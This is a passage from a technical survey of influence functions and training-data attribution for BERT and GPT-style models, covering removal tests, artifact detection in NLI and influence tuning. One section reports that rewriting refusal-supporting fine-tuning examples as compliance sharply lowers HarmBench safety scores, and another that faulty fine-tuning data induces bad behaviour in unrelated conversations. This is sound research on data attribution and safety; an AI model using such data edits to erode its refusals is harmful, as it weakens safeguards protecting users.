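| Known sources | Look for examples that are known to have taught the model something | Which examples come first |

### Removing a tenth of BERT's training data

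Han and colleagues tested group removal. For each test input, they removed 1,000 of the 10,000 training examples, fine-tuned BERT again, and measured the change in its confidence in the original prediction. They repeated this with five random seeds:

| Removed examples | Sentiment | NLI |
|---|---|---|
| Most supporting | −6.00% (±1.12) | −11.62% (±2.09) |
| Most opposing | +0.17% (±0.50) | +2.01% (±1.44) |
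| Scores nearest zero | −1.30% (±0.54) | +1.01% (±0.97) |
| Random | −1.67% (±0.54) | +0.13% (±1.07) |

Removing supporting examples clearly lowered confidence more than removing random ones. Removing opposing examples had little effect, perhaps because the classifiers were already so confident that there was little room for an increase. Han and colleagues conclude that influence functions are reliable for BERT on both tasks.

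The test supports this only for large groups of supporting examples. Errors in individual scores tend to average out over 1,000 examples, so a group can have a large effect even if most of its members are misranked. Suppose that scores and true effects are normally distributed with a correlation of only 0.3, and that effects add up. The top 1,000 examples would then have an average effect 0.53 standard deviations above the mean, or about 530 standard deviations in total, while the total for 1,000 random examples would typically be within about 30 of zero. The scores would easily pass the group test, but they would put two randomly chosen examples in the right order only 60% of the time.

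The removed examples' labels may also explain part of the effect, as in the removal tests by Pezeshkpour and colleagues. For the NLI classifier, Han and colleagues merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into one class, so about a third of the training pairs were entailments. If all 1,000 supporting examples for an entailment prediction were entailments, removing them would lower that share to 26%, which could make the classifier less confident in any entailment.

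### Single removals in larger networks

Koh and Liang found that influence scores agreed well with the effects of removing single examples for an image network with only 2,600 parameters. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested whether this holds for other networks. They measured the true effect of an example by continuing training from the original parameters without it.

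The first experiments used a tiny network trained on Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, for which the exact Hessian could be computed. The rank correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. The curvature of the loss increased with depth, which makes a linear approximation less accurate. LiSSA did only slightly worse than the exact Hessian, so its approximation error was not the main cause of the low correlations.

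The next table shows rank correlations for larger networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). In each case, the test image was the one with the highest loss:

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.87 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
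| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Each figure comes from one test image and the 40 training images with the highest scores, so differences of 0.2 could easily be due to chance. The decline from LeNet to ResNet50 appears on both datasets when the networks have weight decay, which makes it more convincing. The benefit of weight decay is less consistent, since VGG13 and ResNet18 did better without it on CIFAR-10.

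The results also depended on which examples Basu and colleagues tested. For the small digit network, the estimates were accurate for the 100 training images with the highest scores but much less accurate for images around the 30th percentile. Even among the top images, the correlation between the estimates and the retraining results ranged from 0.38 to 0.92, depending on the test image.

### The question that the formula answers

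Bae and colleagues agree that influence functions often fail to predict the effect of retraining, but they attribute most of the mismatch to damping, unfinished training and retraining from random parameters. Because of these three factors, the formula estimates something other than the effect of retraining. Only the linear approximation and inexact methods such as LiSSA cause errors in that estimate.

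They define a quantity that the formula does approximate, the proximal Bregman response. For the removal of example $z_i$, it is the set of parameters $\theta$ that minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_j D_j(\theta, \hat\theta) - \frac{1}{n} L(z_i, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert \theta - \hat\theta \rVert^2$$

The Bregman divergence $D_j$ measures how far the model's output for training example $j$ has moved from its current output. With cross-entropy loss, minimizing the first term amounts to training the model on its own current predictions instead of the original labels. The second term raises the loss on the removed example, and the third is the damping penalty. The result shows how the current model would change if it were made to forget one example while keeping its other predictions much the same.

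Unfinished training can make the comparison with a retrained model misleading, as the model with one parameter and the training values 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows. Suppose that training stopped at $\theta = 5$, before reaching the mean of 4. Removing the value 3 raises the mean to 4.33, so it ought to raise $\theta$ too. But continuing to train without 3 lowers $\theta$ from 5 to 4.33, because it also finishes the training. The proximal Bregman response without damping is 5.67 and the influence function estimates 5.5, so both correctly indicate an increase, even though retraining lowered $\theta$.

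Bae and colleagues trained five networks on MNIST images and removed 20 random training examples, one at a time. These are the rank correlations between the influence estimates and three measures of the change in test loss:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
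| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 removals, a correlation of up to about 0.45 in either direction can arise by chance. The estimates therefore had no detectable correlation with the results of training from scratch, but they correlated strongly with the new quantity for every network except LeNet. In a small transformer language model, unfinished training was the largest source of mismatch. Unfinished training probably matters for BERT classifiers too, since their fine-tuning usually stops early.

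*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts the proximal Bregman response as the target for large models. Researchers can use this well-defined target to compare ways of computing influence, and Bae and colleagues show that it can also help find mislabeled examples. But it doesn't predict what will happen when someone retrains a classifier without certain data. It also doesn't fully explain Han and colleagues' results, because the error from the linear approximation grew sharply as Bae and colleagues removed more examples.

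### Noise from retraining

The measured effects of single removals can also be unreliable. Basu and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs and found correlations below 0.15 for two test images. They then trained the original network for two more passes without removing any photographs. The loss fell by 0.679 on one test image and rose by 0.066 on the other. Changes like these can easily hide the effect of removing one photograph.

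The random seed adds more noise when training starts from scratch. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) therefore treats the result of training as a distribution over possible models. The effect of an example is then the difference between the distributions with and without it, and the simplest summary is the difference in average test loss over many seeds. Averaging over 50 independent seeds reduces the noise by a factor of about seven.

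Li and colleagues followed this approach to test LoRIF, their compressed version of influence functions. They trained GPT-2 small on 1,024 passages and chose 50 of them at random before computing any scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the passages and 50 models that each left out one of the chosen passages, 2,550 runs in all. Models with the same seed started from the same parameters and saw the data in the same order. When they left out a passage, they removed it from its batch and kept the others in place.

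The measured effects and the influence scores were each averaged over the seeds, and the rank correlation between them was computed across the 50 removed passages for each of 487 test passages. The mean correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA, an earlier compressed method. A correlation of 0.4 means that the scores put a little under two thirds of pairs of removed passages in the right order.

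This is good evidence that the scores contain information about the effect of removing a single passage, especially since the choice of passages did not depend on their scores. Some noise probably remained after averaging, so the true agreement may be higher. But the confidence intervals, about ±0.012, account only for the choice of test passages, and a different set of 50 removed passages might have given a noticeably different result. Removing one passage out of 1,024 is also a much larger change than removing one from a training set of normal size.

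### Following every training step

Unrolled methods avoid the assumption that training reached a minimum by calculating how an example's effect develops during training. Let $d_t$ be the rate at which the parameters at step $t$ change with the weight of example $z_i$. For plain gradient descent with a step size of $\eta$,

$$d_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\, d_t - \eta\, b_t \nabla L(z_i, \theta_t)$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss on the current batch and $b_t$ is the example's share of that batch, or zero if the batch doesn't include it. The last term is the immediate effect of using the example. The first term carries earlier effects forward and shrinks them in directions where the loss curves upward, provided that the step size is small enough. An example that the model saw early can therefore have less effect than the same example seen late. TracIn adds up only the immediate effects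 and ignores what later steps do to them.

SOURCE (Bae and others, 2024) approximates this calculation, and MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) also uses unrolling. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, both methods should match the effects of single removals more closely, but they are hard to scale to many test inputs. They also need information about the training run that the model's publisher may not have kept. Because the calculation follows one run with one data order, its result may not hold for another seed.

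### Predicting models trained on random subsets

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well influence scores predict the outputs of models trained on random subsets of the training data, each usually half the full set. For a given test input, the predicted output for each subset is based on the sum of the scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the retrained models' outputs, averaged over test inputs.

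In the model with four training values and a test value of 2, the influence scores of 1, 2, 3 and 10 are 6, 4, 2 and −12. Training on each possible pair gives:

| Training values | Sum of scores | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 10 | 0.125 |
| 1 and 3 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 6 | 0.125 |
| 1 and 10 | −6 | 6.125 |
| 2 and 10 | −8 | 8 |
| 3 and 10 | −10 | 10.125 |

A higher sum should mean a lower loss, and the LDS is 0.90. The scores rank the wrong pair first, but this barely lowers the LDS because they correctly rank every pair with the value 10 below every pair without it. The LDS can therefore be high even when there are errors at the top of the ranking.

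Li and colleagues used linear datamodeling scores to measure the quality of the methods they compared on GPT-2 small. The large version of LoRIF did slightly better than LoGRA on this measure, as it did in the single-removal test.

For ten test passages, Li and colleagues also removed the highest- or lowest-scoring passages from the full training set of 232,585 and retrained with three seeds. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. With LoRIF's scores, removing the most supporting 1% raised perplexity by 2.87, and removing the most opposing 1% lowered it by 0.68. Removing 25% raised it by 13.11 and lowered it by 4.25, respectively. Removing data also meant fewer training steps, which probably exaggerated the increases but makes the decreases more convincing, since less training would normally raise perplexity. Opposing examples clearly had an effect here,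 unlike in Han and colleagues' sentiment test.

### Looking for the data that taught the model

Removal tests show whether the selected examples matter, but not whether they have the property one would expect. To test for that property, Sindlinger and colleagues first found properties that a model learned from identifiable sentences. They trained one model with all the sentences that their filters matched and one without them, and kept only the test cases that the first model got right and the second got wrong. They then checked whether the matched sentences ranked high among the first model's influential examples.

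The experiments used GPT-2 models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. One property was the use of words such as "anymore", which normally require a negation, so "I'm not playing anymore" is correct but "I'm playing anymore" is not. At the largest size, removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy on such pairs from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Their main measure was the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that had the property. To rank the sentences, they subtracted each one's influence on the incorrect test sentence from its influence on the correct one. For the largest model, the best methods reached:

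| Property | Best share in the top ten |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| Words such as "anymore" | up to 51% |
| Word order in questions such as "Which girls ran?" | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself" but not "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, general corpus | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

BM25, a formula for keyword search, found sentences with the right reflexive pronoun 100% of the time. It did about as well as the best influence method on questions and worse on everything else. The subtraction also requires knowing the incorrect alternative. Influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough for reflexives or for words such as "anymore".

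The evidence is weaker for facts because the removal had less effect. Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences that mention both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and many that mention only one. Accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 percentage points, leaving 52 usable facts for the general corpus and 261 for Wikipedia. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two names. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute the high ranking of these fragments to scaling gradients to length one, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. They also trained with only one seed.

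A sentence that lacks the property may still deserve a top rank. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it could still teach a model to match a pronoun with "boy". In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether such indirect evidence matters. They trained five models on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they excluded the sentences that contained it directly, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and retrained.

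For every phenomenon and every model, removing the selected sentences lowered accuracy on new test pairs more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences selected for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, while removing those selected for another phenomenon lowered it by 0.3. The selected sentences were therefore not just generally useful training data. This is stronger evidence than Han and colleagues' test, though the scores were for hundreds of test pairs at once and are less informative about any single prediction.

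### When many examples teach the same thing

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on documents about made-up functions, such as one that always returns the same value. They then measured what share of the documents about a function ranked at the top for a question about that function.

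When each function had one document, TRAK, a method based on randomly projected gradients, found about 90% of the documents and EK-FAC found 70%. When each function had 50 differently worded documents, TRAK found less than 10% and EK-FAC found 45%. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the questions reduced TRAK's result to almost zero.

Part of this drop could reflect a conflict between predicting the effect of removing one document and finding the documents that teach a fact. If 50 documents teach the same fact, removing one will probably not change the model's answer. A method that predicts single removals perfectly would then give all 50 low scores and fail the search test.

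Yu and colleagues found another cause in the loss function. If $p$ is the probability of the correct token, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1 - p)\, \nabla\!\left(-\log \frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

Once the model has learned a fact, the gradient almost vanishes even for the token it learned the fact from, as it does for other text the model fits well. Yu and colleagues removed the factor $1 - p$, which causes this, by computing gradients from the log-odds. They tested the new rankings on an existing benchmark of facts by removing the top-ranked documents and retraining. At the largest removal size, removing the documents TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy by 40% instead of 8%. A second change, counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, increased the effect from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for the gradient dot product.

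The influence formula uses the gradient of the loss the model was trained on, so in theory, changing the loss makes the score a worse estimate of the effect of slightly changing a training document's weight. But changing the loss made the scores better at finding groups of documents whose removal mattered. A group of 50 documents can have a large effect together even if each has a tiny effect alone.

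### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting examples

Some results on large language models are much less encouraging. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite two earlier studies, including *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2025), that found that deleting or upweighting influential examples often has little more effect than doing the same to random ones. They wanted to know whether influence functions had selected the wrong examples or whether reweighting an example was a weak intervention.

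They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and used EK-FAC to rank training examples by their estimated influence on whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They selected 2.5% of the training data from each end of the ranking. In separate runs, they deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or rewrote their responses without changing the instructions. The data order was the same in every run.

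Deleting and upweighting the examples had unstable effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted, and other weights did not help. Rewriting the responses as refusals made the models decline more often, and rewriting them as answers made the models decline less often. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples.

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo2-7B. The table shows scores on HarmBench, a safety test on which higher is better. The unmodified model scored 0.841:

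| Change | Supporting refusal | Opposing refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite as refusals | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite as compliance | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of examples that supported refusal lowered the refusal score, and doubling the weight of opposing examples raised it, the opposite of what the influence scores predicted. These differences are small and could be noise. Rewriting responses as compliance had a large effect, and the score fell most when the rewritten examples were ones that supported refusal. But on another set of harmful requests, rewriting supporting examples lowered the score from 0.792 to 0.334, and rewriting random ones lowered it to 0.346, so choosing supporting examples made almost no difference.

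Rewriting responses does not test the influence formula, because a new response has a different gradient. But it does suggest that the ranking can find examples related to a behavior even when it does not predict the effect of removing them. The fine-tuning data may also contain so many similar examples that deleting 2.5% makes little difference.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) got better results from deletion in *Concept Influence*, perhaps partly because a larger share of their data was relevant. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on datasets in which half the examples contained bad medical advice, insecure code or other faults. This made the model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Filtering out the most influential examples reduced this behavior in every setting, and training only on the most influential ones increased it. When half the data have a fault that causes the behavior, filtering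 with even a rough ranking can remove much of the faulty data.

### Reading a top-ranked example

In Han and colleagues' study, a training pair with "Because you're having fun" as both premise and hypothesis ranked among the strongest supporters of the entailment prediction about the manager and the secretary. This ranking is reasonable evidence that giving the pair slightly more weight would make the current classifier more confident in that prediction. It is much weaker evidence that the pair matters more than the one ranked fiftieth, or that a classifier trained without it would be less confident, since MNLI contains many other entailments with high word overlap.

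The rank also doesn't show which feature of the pair matters, which could be the overlap, the label, the short length or something less obvious. A researcher who suspects overlap can test the top-ranked examples as a group by removing them, retraining with several seeds, and comparing the results with those from removing the same number of random entailments of similar length.

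## Measuring reliance on an artifact from influential examples

Word scores and influence scores can explain the same prediction, so comparing them is an easy check on both. If a classifier labels a review positive mainly because of the word "great", positive training reviews that contain "great" should be among the examples that most strongly support that prediction.

### Salient words and influential examples

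Han and colleagues made this comparison on their two BERT classifiers, using 50 sentiment sentences and 30 NLI pairs from HANS in which every hypothesis word also occurs in the premise. They scored words by signed gradient × input for the predicted label.

One experiment picked three words from each input: those with the most positive, most negative and median importance scores. For each word, it averaged the influence scores of the training examples that contained the word and had the predicted label. In sentiment analysis, examples containing the most positive word were more influential than the others. In natural language inference (NLI), the trend was reversed.

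In another experiment, they deleted each of the three words from the input, recomputed the influence scores, and checked how many of the top training examples were still at the top. With 10,000 training examples, the top 0.1% is a list of ten:

| Deleted word | Sentiment, top 0.1% | Sentiment, top 1% | NLI, top 0.1% | NLI, top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most positive | 65.2% | 72.0% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
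| Median | 84.2% | 89.1% | 79.3% | 84.0% |
| Most negative | 75.6% | 82.4% | 33.0% | 40.9% |

Deleting the word that most supports a prediction should change the list of influential examples the most, and in sentiment analysis it did. In NLI, deleting the word that counts most against the prediction changed the list more, although this should only increase the classifier's confidence in the same prediction.

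Han and colleagues' explanation is that NLI decisions depend on interactions between words, which a score for each word cannot express. This makes sense for the experiment that matched training examples by word. "Great" means much the same in a training review as in a test review, but if "encouraged" matters in a HANS pair because it occurs in both sentences, the training pairs that taught the classifier to rely on repeated words will mostly repeat other words. That would explain why there was no relation in NLI, but not why the trend reversed.

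The two methods also agreed more in the deletion experiment than this explanation suggests. In NLI, deleting either the highest- or lowest-scoring word replaced more than half of the top ten examples, while deleting the median word replaced only about a fifth. So gradient × input picked out words that mattered to the influence ranking, and the two methods disagreed mainly about the sign. The word scores could be the problem, since signed gradient × input also did badly for BERT in Atanasova and colleagues' tests. But in those tests it did badly on both film reviews and NLI, so it is unclear why it would fail only on NLI here.

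Changed predictions are another possible cause. If a deletion changed the prediction, and Han and colleagues then computed scores for the new label, the ranking would have reversed and almost none of the old top ten would have remained. They do not report how often predictions changed.

Noise in the influence scores probably explains less. LiSSA samples training examples at random, so the list could change slightly even without a deletion, but the results for the median word suggest that this affects at most a fifth of the top ten. Chance differences between inputs are a bigger concern. If the overlap between lists varied by 30 percentage points from one HANS pair to another, a gap of 13 points over 30 pairs would be less than two standard errors.

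The comparison might also give different results for another classifier trained on the same data. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, found that influence functions, TracIn, representer points and gradient similarity are all extremely sensitive to the initial weights, the order of the training data and the batch size. The disagreement in NLI is therefore a reason to be careful with signed word scores, but weak evidence that influence functions suit NLI better.

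### Fitting a curve to overlap and influence

One can check whether the most influential training examples share a suspected artifact, although influence scores do not show which feature of an example matters. For the HANS pair about the manager and the secretary, the strongest supporting examples included the premise "Do it now, think 'bout it later" with the hypothesis "Don't think about it now, just do it". In the strongest opposing examples, the premise and hypothesis also shared many words, but the pairs were labeled non-entailment.

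Han and colleagues turned this observation into a measure. For one test input, let $s_i$ be the standardized influence score of training example $i$, and $o_i$ its lexical overlap. They fit the curve

$$o_i \approx a s_i^2 + b s_i + c$$

and use $a$ as the measure of how far the artifact is concentrated among the most influential examples. A straight line would not work, because the artifact should appear at both ends of the ranking. An entailment with high overlap teaches the classifier to trust overlap, and a non-entailment with high overlap teaches it not to. Suppose five training examples have scores of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and overlaps of 0.8, 0.35, 0.2, 0.35 and 0.8. The best straight line is flat, but the curve fits exactly with $a = 0.15$.

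The average coefficients for the NLI classifier, in thousandths, were:

| Test inputs | Lexical overlap | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| HANS pairs predicted as entailment | 3.28 | |
| HANS pairs predicted as non-entailment | 3.30 | |
| 50 ordinary MNLI pairs | 0.65 | |
| HANS pairs labeled entailment | 3.05 | −1.13 |
| The same pairs with a negated hypothesis | 0.53 | 0.27 |

The squared term has a coefficient of 0.0033, so it adds about 0.03 to the expected overlap of a training example three standard deviations from the mean, and 0.33 to that of an example ten standard deviations away. The measure therefore depends heavily on a few examples with extreme scores.

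Because the coefficient was the same for both predictions, Han and colleagues conclude that the classifier still recognizes overlap when it predicts non-entailment. This may be true, but the coefficient could hardly have differed, since computing influence for the other label only reverses the sign of every standardized score, and squaring removes the sign. The coefficient therefore cannot show whether overlap pushed the classifier toward its prediction or away from it. That would require comparing the labels of high-overlap examples with positive and negative influence.

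Han and colleagues concluded from the lower value for ordinary MNLI pairs that the classifier relies less on overlap for them. But ordinary pairs usually have less overlap than HANS pairs, so the average could be low even if the classifier relies on overlap whenever it is high. Grouping the MNLI pairs by their own overlap would help separate these possibilities.

For the negated pairs, Han and colleagues changed hypotheses such as "The lawyers saw the professor" to "The lawyers did not see the professor", which also changes the correct label to non-entailment. The overlap coefficient fell by more than 80%, and the negation coefficient went from negative to positive. They interpret this as two artifacts competing. But the edit also lowers the overlap of the test pair. All five words of the original hypothesis occur in the premise, but only four of the seven words in the negated one do. "The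 lawyers never saw the professor" would have been a cleaner test, because five of its six words occur in the premise.

Guo and colleagues studied the influence of training pairs on a classifier trained on HANS. They found that pairs from the part of HANS where the hypothesis can use any words from the premise were noticeably more influential than other pairs, both as supporting and as opposing examples. This held for test pairs from all three parts of HANS.

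### Why a high coefficient is not enough

Han and colleagues call an artifact's presence in the most influential examples a necessary but not sufficient condition for concluding that the classifier used it. If a classifier decides by overlap, training on a high-overlap pair should change its output for other high-overlap pairs, so such pairs should be influential. If they are not, that is evidence against the classifier relying on overlap.

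Influential examples that share an artifact with the test input don't prove that the classifier relies on it, because they can share other features too. High-overlap pairs in MNLI might also tend to have short hypotheses, for instance, and the classifier could be using the length. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that a training example can score highly because of a feature that merely occurs together with the one under study. They also found that, among top-ranked sentences with the grammatical property being tested, few contained a different word of the relevant kind from the one in the test sentence. The share was about 30% when the property was the use of words such as "anymore" and "ever", and less than 3% for two of the other three properties. So influential examples may share a specific word with the test input instead of a general pattern, and one should rule this out before concluding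 that the classifier relies on the pattern.

A low coefficient also does not rule out reliance on the artifact. Once a classifier has learned the shortcut from thousands of entailment examples with lexical overlap, it fits those examples well, so each may have little influence.

The measure also works only for an artifact that someone already suspects. Han and colleagues had to choose to plot overlap rather than, say, punctuation without guidance from the influence scores. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate this choice with a large language model that reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. Each pattern is a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text, such as a test for "never" in the hypothesis. They then use a statistical test to keep only the patterns associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.

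To test whether a classifier uses a pattern, one language model removes the pattern from a text with as small an edit as possible, and another checks that the correct label is still the same. If the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern falls reliably, the classifier is taken to use the pattern. In a manual check of 100 edited pairs, 94 kept their correct label.

On MNLI, the procedure found ten patterns, including negation in the hypothesis and three forms of lexical overlap. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six. Neither used the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it was strongly associated with contradiction (odds ratio 10). This is direct evidence that a classifier can ignore a strong artifact in its training data.

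When a text contains several patterns, the model edits them out together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each one. The procedure also misses anything that nobody can write as a simple rule, such as style. Despite these weaknesses, an edit tests the classifier's use of a feature more directly than a curve fitted to influence scores does.

### A conflicting test on HANS

Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested whether different ranking methods retrieve high-overlap examples. They followed Han and colleagues in fine-tuning BERT on 10,000 MNLI pairs with two labels. From 1,000 random HANS pairs, they took those that the classifier wrongly labeled as entailment, and measured the average overlap of the highest-ranked training examples:

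| Ranking | Top example | Top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Influence function | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Representer points | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| RelatIF (normalized influence) | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Neighbors, Euclidean distance | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Neighbors, cosine | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Neighbors, dot product | 0.44 | 0.44 |

They conclude that gradient methods without normalization do not seem useful for identifying lexical overlap. Their numbers are closer to those of Han and colleagues than this conclusion suggests. If influence scores followed a normal distribution, the top ten of 10,000 would average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. A coefficient of 3.3 thousandths would then raise their overlap by only about 0.03, from 0.40 to 0.43. This does not prove that the results agree, because real influence scores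 often have more extreme outliers, which would make the predicted rise larger. But it shows that a clear curve over 10,000 examples can occur alongside a top-ten list that looks almost random.

The outliers probably account for much of the difference between the methods. In both MNLI and SST-2, the same few training examples with large gradients topped Pezeshkpour and colleagues' influence rankings for almost any input. With normalization, the top examples are instead similar to the test input, which for HANS inputs means they have high overlap.

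If the same outliers dominated Han and colleagues' scores, they could have raised the coefficient for every input. That could explain why the values for the two predictions were nearly identical, but not why the value was much lower for ordinary MNLI pairs or why it fell sharply after negation. The coefficient must therefore depend partly on the input.

The two studies differ in other ways. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used only misclassified pairs and looked at only one end of the ranking. They also computed influence from the last layer only, which probably matters little. Their classifier may have been weaker, with 71.2% accuracy on MNLI compared with 84.6% in the other study, unless the lower figure is for all three labels.

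Nearest neighbors did as well as normalized influence only when the text vectors came from the fine-tuned classifier. With vectors from Sentence-BERT, a general-purpose model without this fine-tuning, the neighbors' overlap was 0.38 to 0.41, about the same as for random examples. So BERT probably learned to represent overlap during fine-tuning on MNLI. It would need to do so in order to use overlap, but this result doesn't prove that it used it.

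The labels could explain part of the effect, as in their removal test. Entailments in MNLI have more overlap than other pairs, and they may dominate the ranking for an entailment prediction.

### Making influence independent of the cue

If influential examples show that a classifier relies on an artifact, removing that reliance should make the classifier more accurate where the artifact is misleading. Han and Tsvetkov (2021) tried this in *Influence Tuning* by changing the influence scores during training.

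They take a training example $t$ and two small groups of other examples with the same label. The examples $a_1, \dots, a_k$ contain the same spurious cue as $t$, while $b_1, \dots, b_k$ contain a different one. If the classifier ignores the cue, both groups should have about the same influence on $t$. Influence tuning therefore minimizes

$$J = \left( \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^k I(a_i, t) - \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^k I(b_i, t) \right)^2$$

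where $I$ is the gradient cosine. Training alternates between this loss and the ordinary one, with three to five examples per group. Because $I$ already contains gradients, minimizing $J$ requires second derivatives.

A faster version, embedding tuning, uses only the last-layer weights for the correct label. The gradient cosine then reduces to the cosine between two text vectors, so embedding tuning in effect makes texts with the same label equally similar whether or not they share the cue.

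Han and Tsvetkov tested both versions on two datasets with known cues. In TextLen, which has 1,500 training sentences, the task is to tell short sentences (about 15 words) from long ones (about 25). Each sentence starts with "Positive" or "Negative", and this word matches the class in 90% of the training sentences but only half of the test sentences. In MSGS, a dataset of artificial sentences, the class depends on whether the main verb ends in "-ing". The order of "the" and "a" also matches the class in 99.7% of the training sentences but only 66.7% of the test sentences.

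They compared the two versions with adversarial training, in which a second classifier tries to recover the cue from BERT's text vectors while BERT learns to prevent this. The table shows test accuracy over five random seeds:

| Training | TextLen | MSGS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.00% | 75.33% |
| Adversarial training | 78.44% | 83.41% |
| Influence tuning | 80.48% | 88.23% |
| Embedding tuning | 82.20% | 87.45% |
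| Ordinary fine-tuning without the cue | 84.96% | not tested |

Both versions did significantly better than ordinary fine-tuning on both datasets. On TextLen, influence tuning also reduced the average difference in influence between the two groups from 0.093 to 0.035, compared with 0.019 for a model trained without the cue. This closes almost 80% of the gap in influence but half of the gap in accuracy. Influence tuning directly minimizes the difference in influence, so a low value is weaker evidence that the model ignores the cue than it would be after ordinary training.

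The gains only partly support the diagnosis. They show that making influence independent of a cue can reduce reliance on it, as expected if the influence difference reflects reliance. But embedding tuning, which adjusts the similarity of text vectors, did about as well, and it could work even if the gradient cosine poorly estimated the effects of retraining.

Influence tuning also requires someone to know the cue in advance and mark it in the training data. Han and Tsvetkov therefore tested their methods with marks on only 5%, 10% or 20% of the training examples. They say their methods still beat the baselines, but five of the twelve results were less accurate than adversarial training, which had marks for all the data. All twelve were better than ordinary fine-tuning. The averages leave out runs that failed to learn the training set, and some differences look like noise. On MSGS, for instance,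 influence tuning scored 93.57% with half the marks and 88.23% with all of them.

### Fine-tuning on influential examples

Another way to correct a classifier is to train it further on examples chosen with influence functions. Any improvement supports the influence ranking only if the chosen examples work better than others, so Luo and colleagues also rewrote randomly chosen examples for comparison.

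Guo and colleagues made a similar comparison for an MNLI classifier. They chose a few labeled HANS pairs as anchors, found the MNLI training pairs that would most reduce the loss on the anchors, trained on those pairs, and repeated the process. Accuracy on HANS rose by more than 5.8 percentage points, about 2.5 points more than from training on the anchors themselves. Random MNLI pairs helped less, and the pairs ranked as most harmful lowered accuracy, so the ranking was informative. But in the part of HANS that tests lexical overlap, the loss fell without a rise in accuracy, so the classifier became less sure of its wrong answers but didn't change them.

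In *HILDIF*, Zylberajch, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) added human feedback. They picked five anchors from MNLI's validation data, four with high lexical overlap and one whose hypothesis was a contiguous stretch of the premise. In one anchor, the hypothesis swaps the two places in the premise "From Cockpit Country to St. Ann's Bay". For each anchor, they used Guo and colleagues' fast method to find the 10 or 20 most helpful training examples.

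An expert then rated each training example's similarity to its anchor from 1 to 5, counting the two as similar if they contained the same type of shortcut or artifact. For each point of the rating, the program made ten variants of the example by replacing words with synonyms or translating the text into another language and back, so an example rated 5 produced 50 new training examples. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the classifier on these variants.

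The results on HANS with 20 influential examples per anchor, averaged over three random seeds, were:

| Procedure | Non-entailed, any words | Non-entailed, contiguous stretch | Non-entailed, grammatical unit | Entailed, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.0% | 1.3% | 5.7% | 99.5% |
| HILDIF with chosen anchors | 20.8% | 18.8% | 41.6% | 94.3% |
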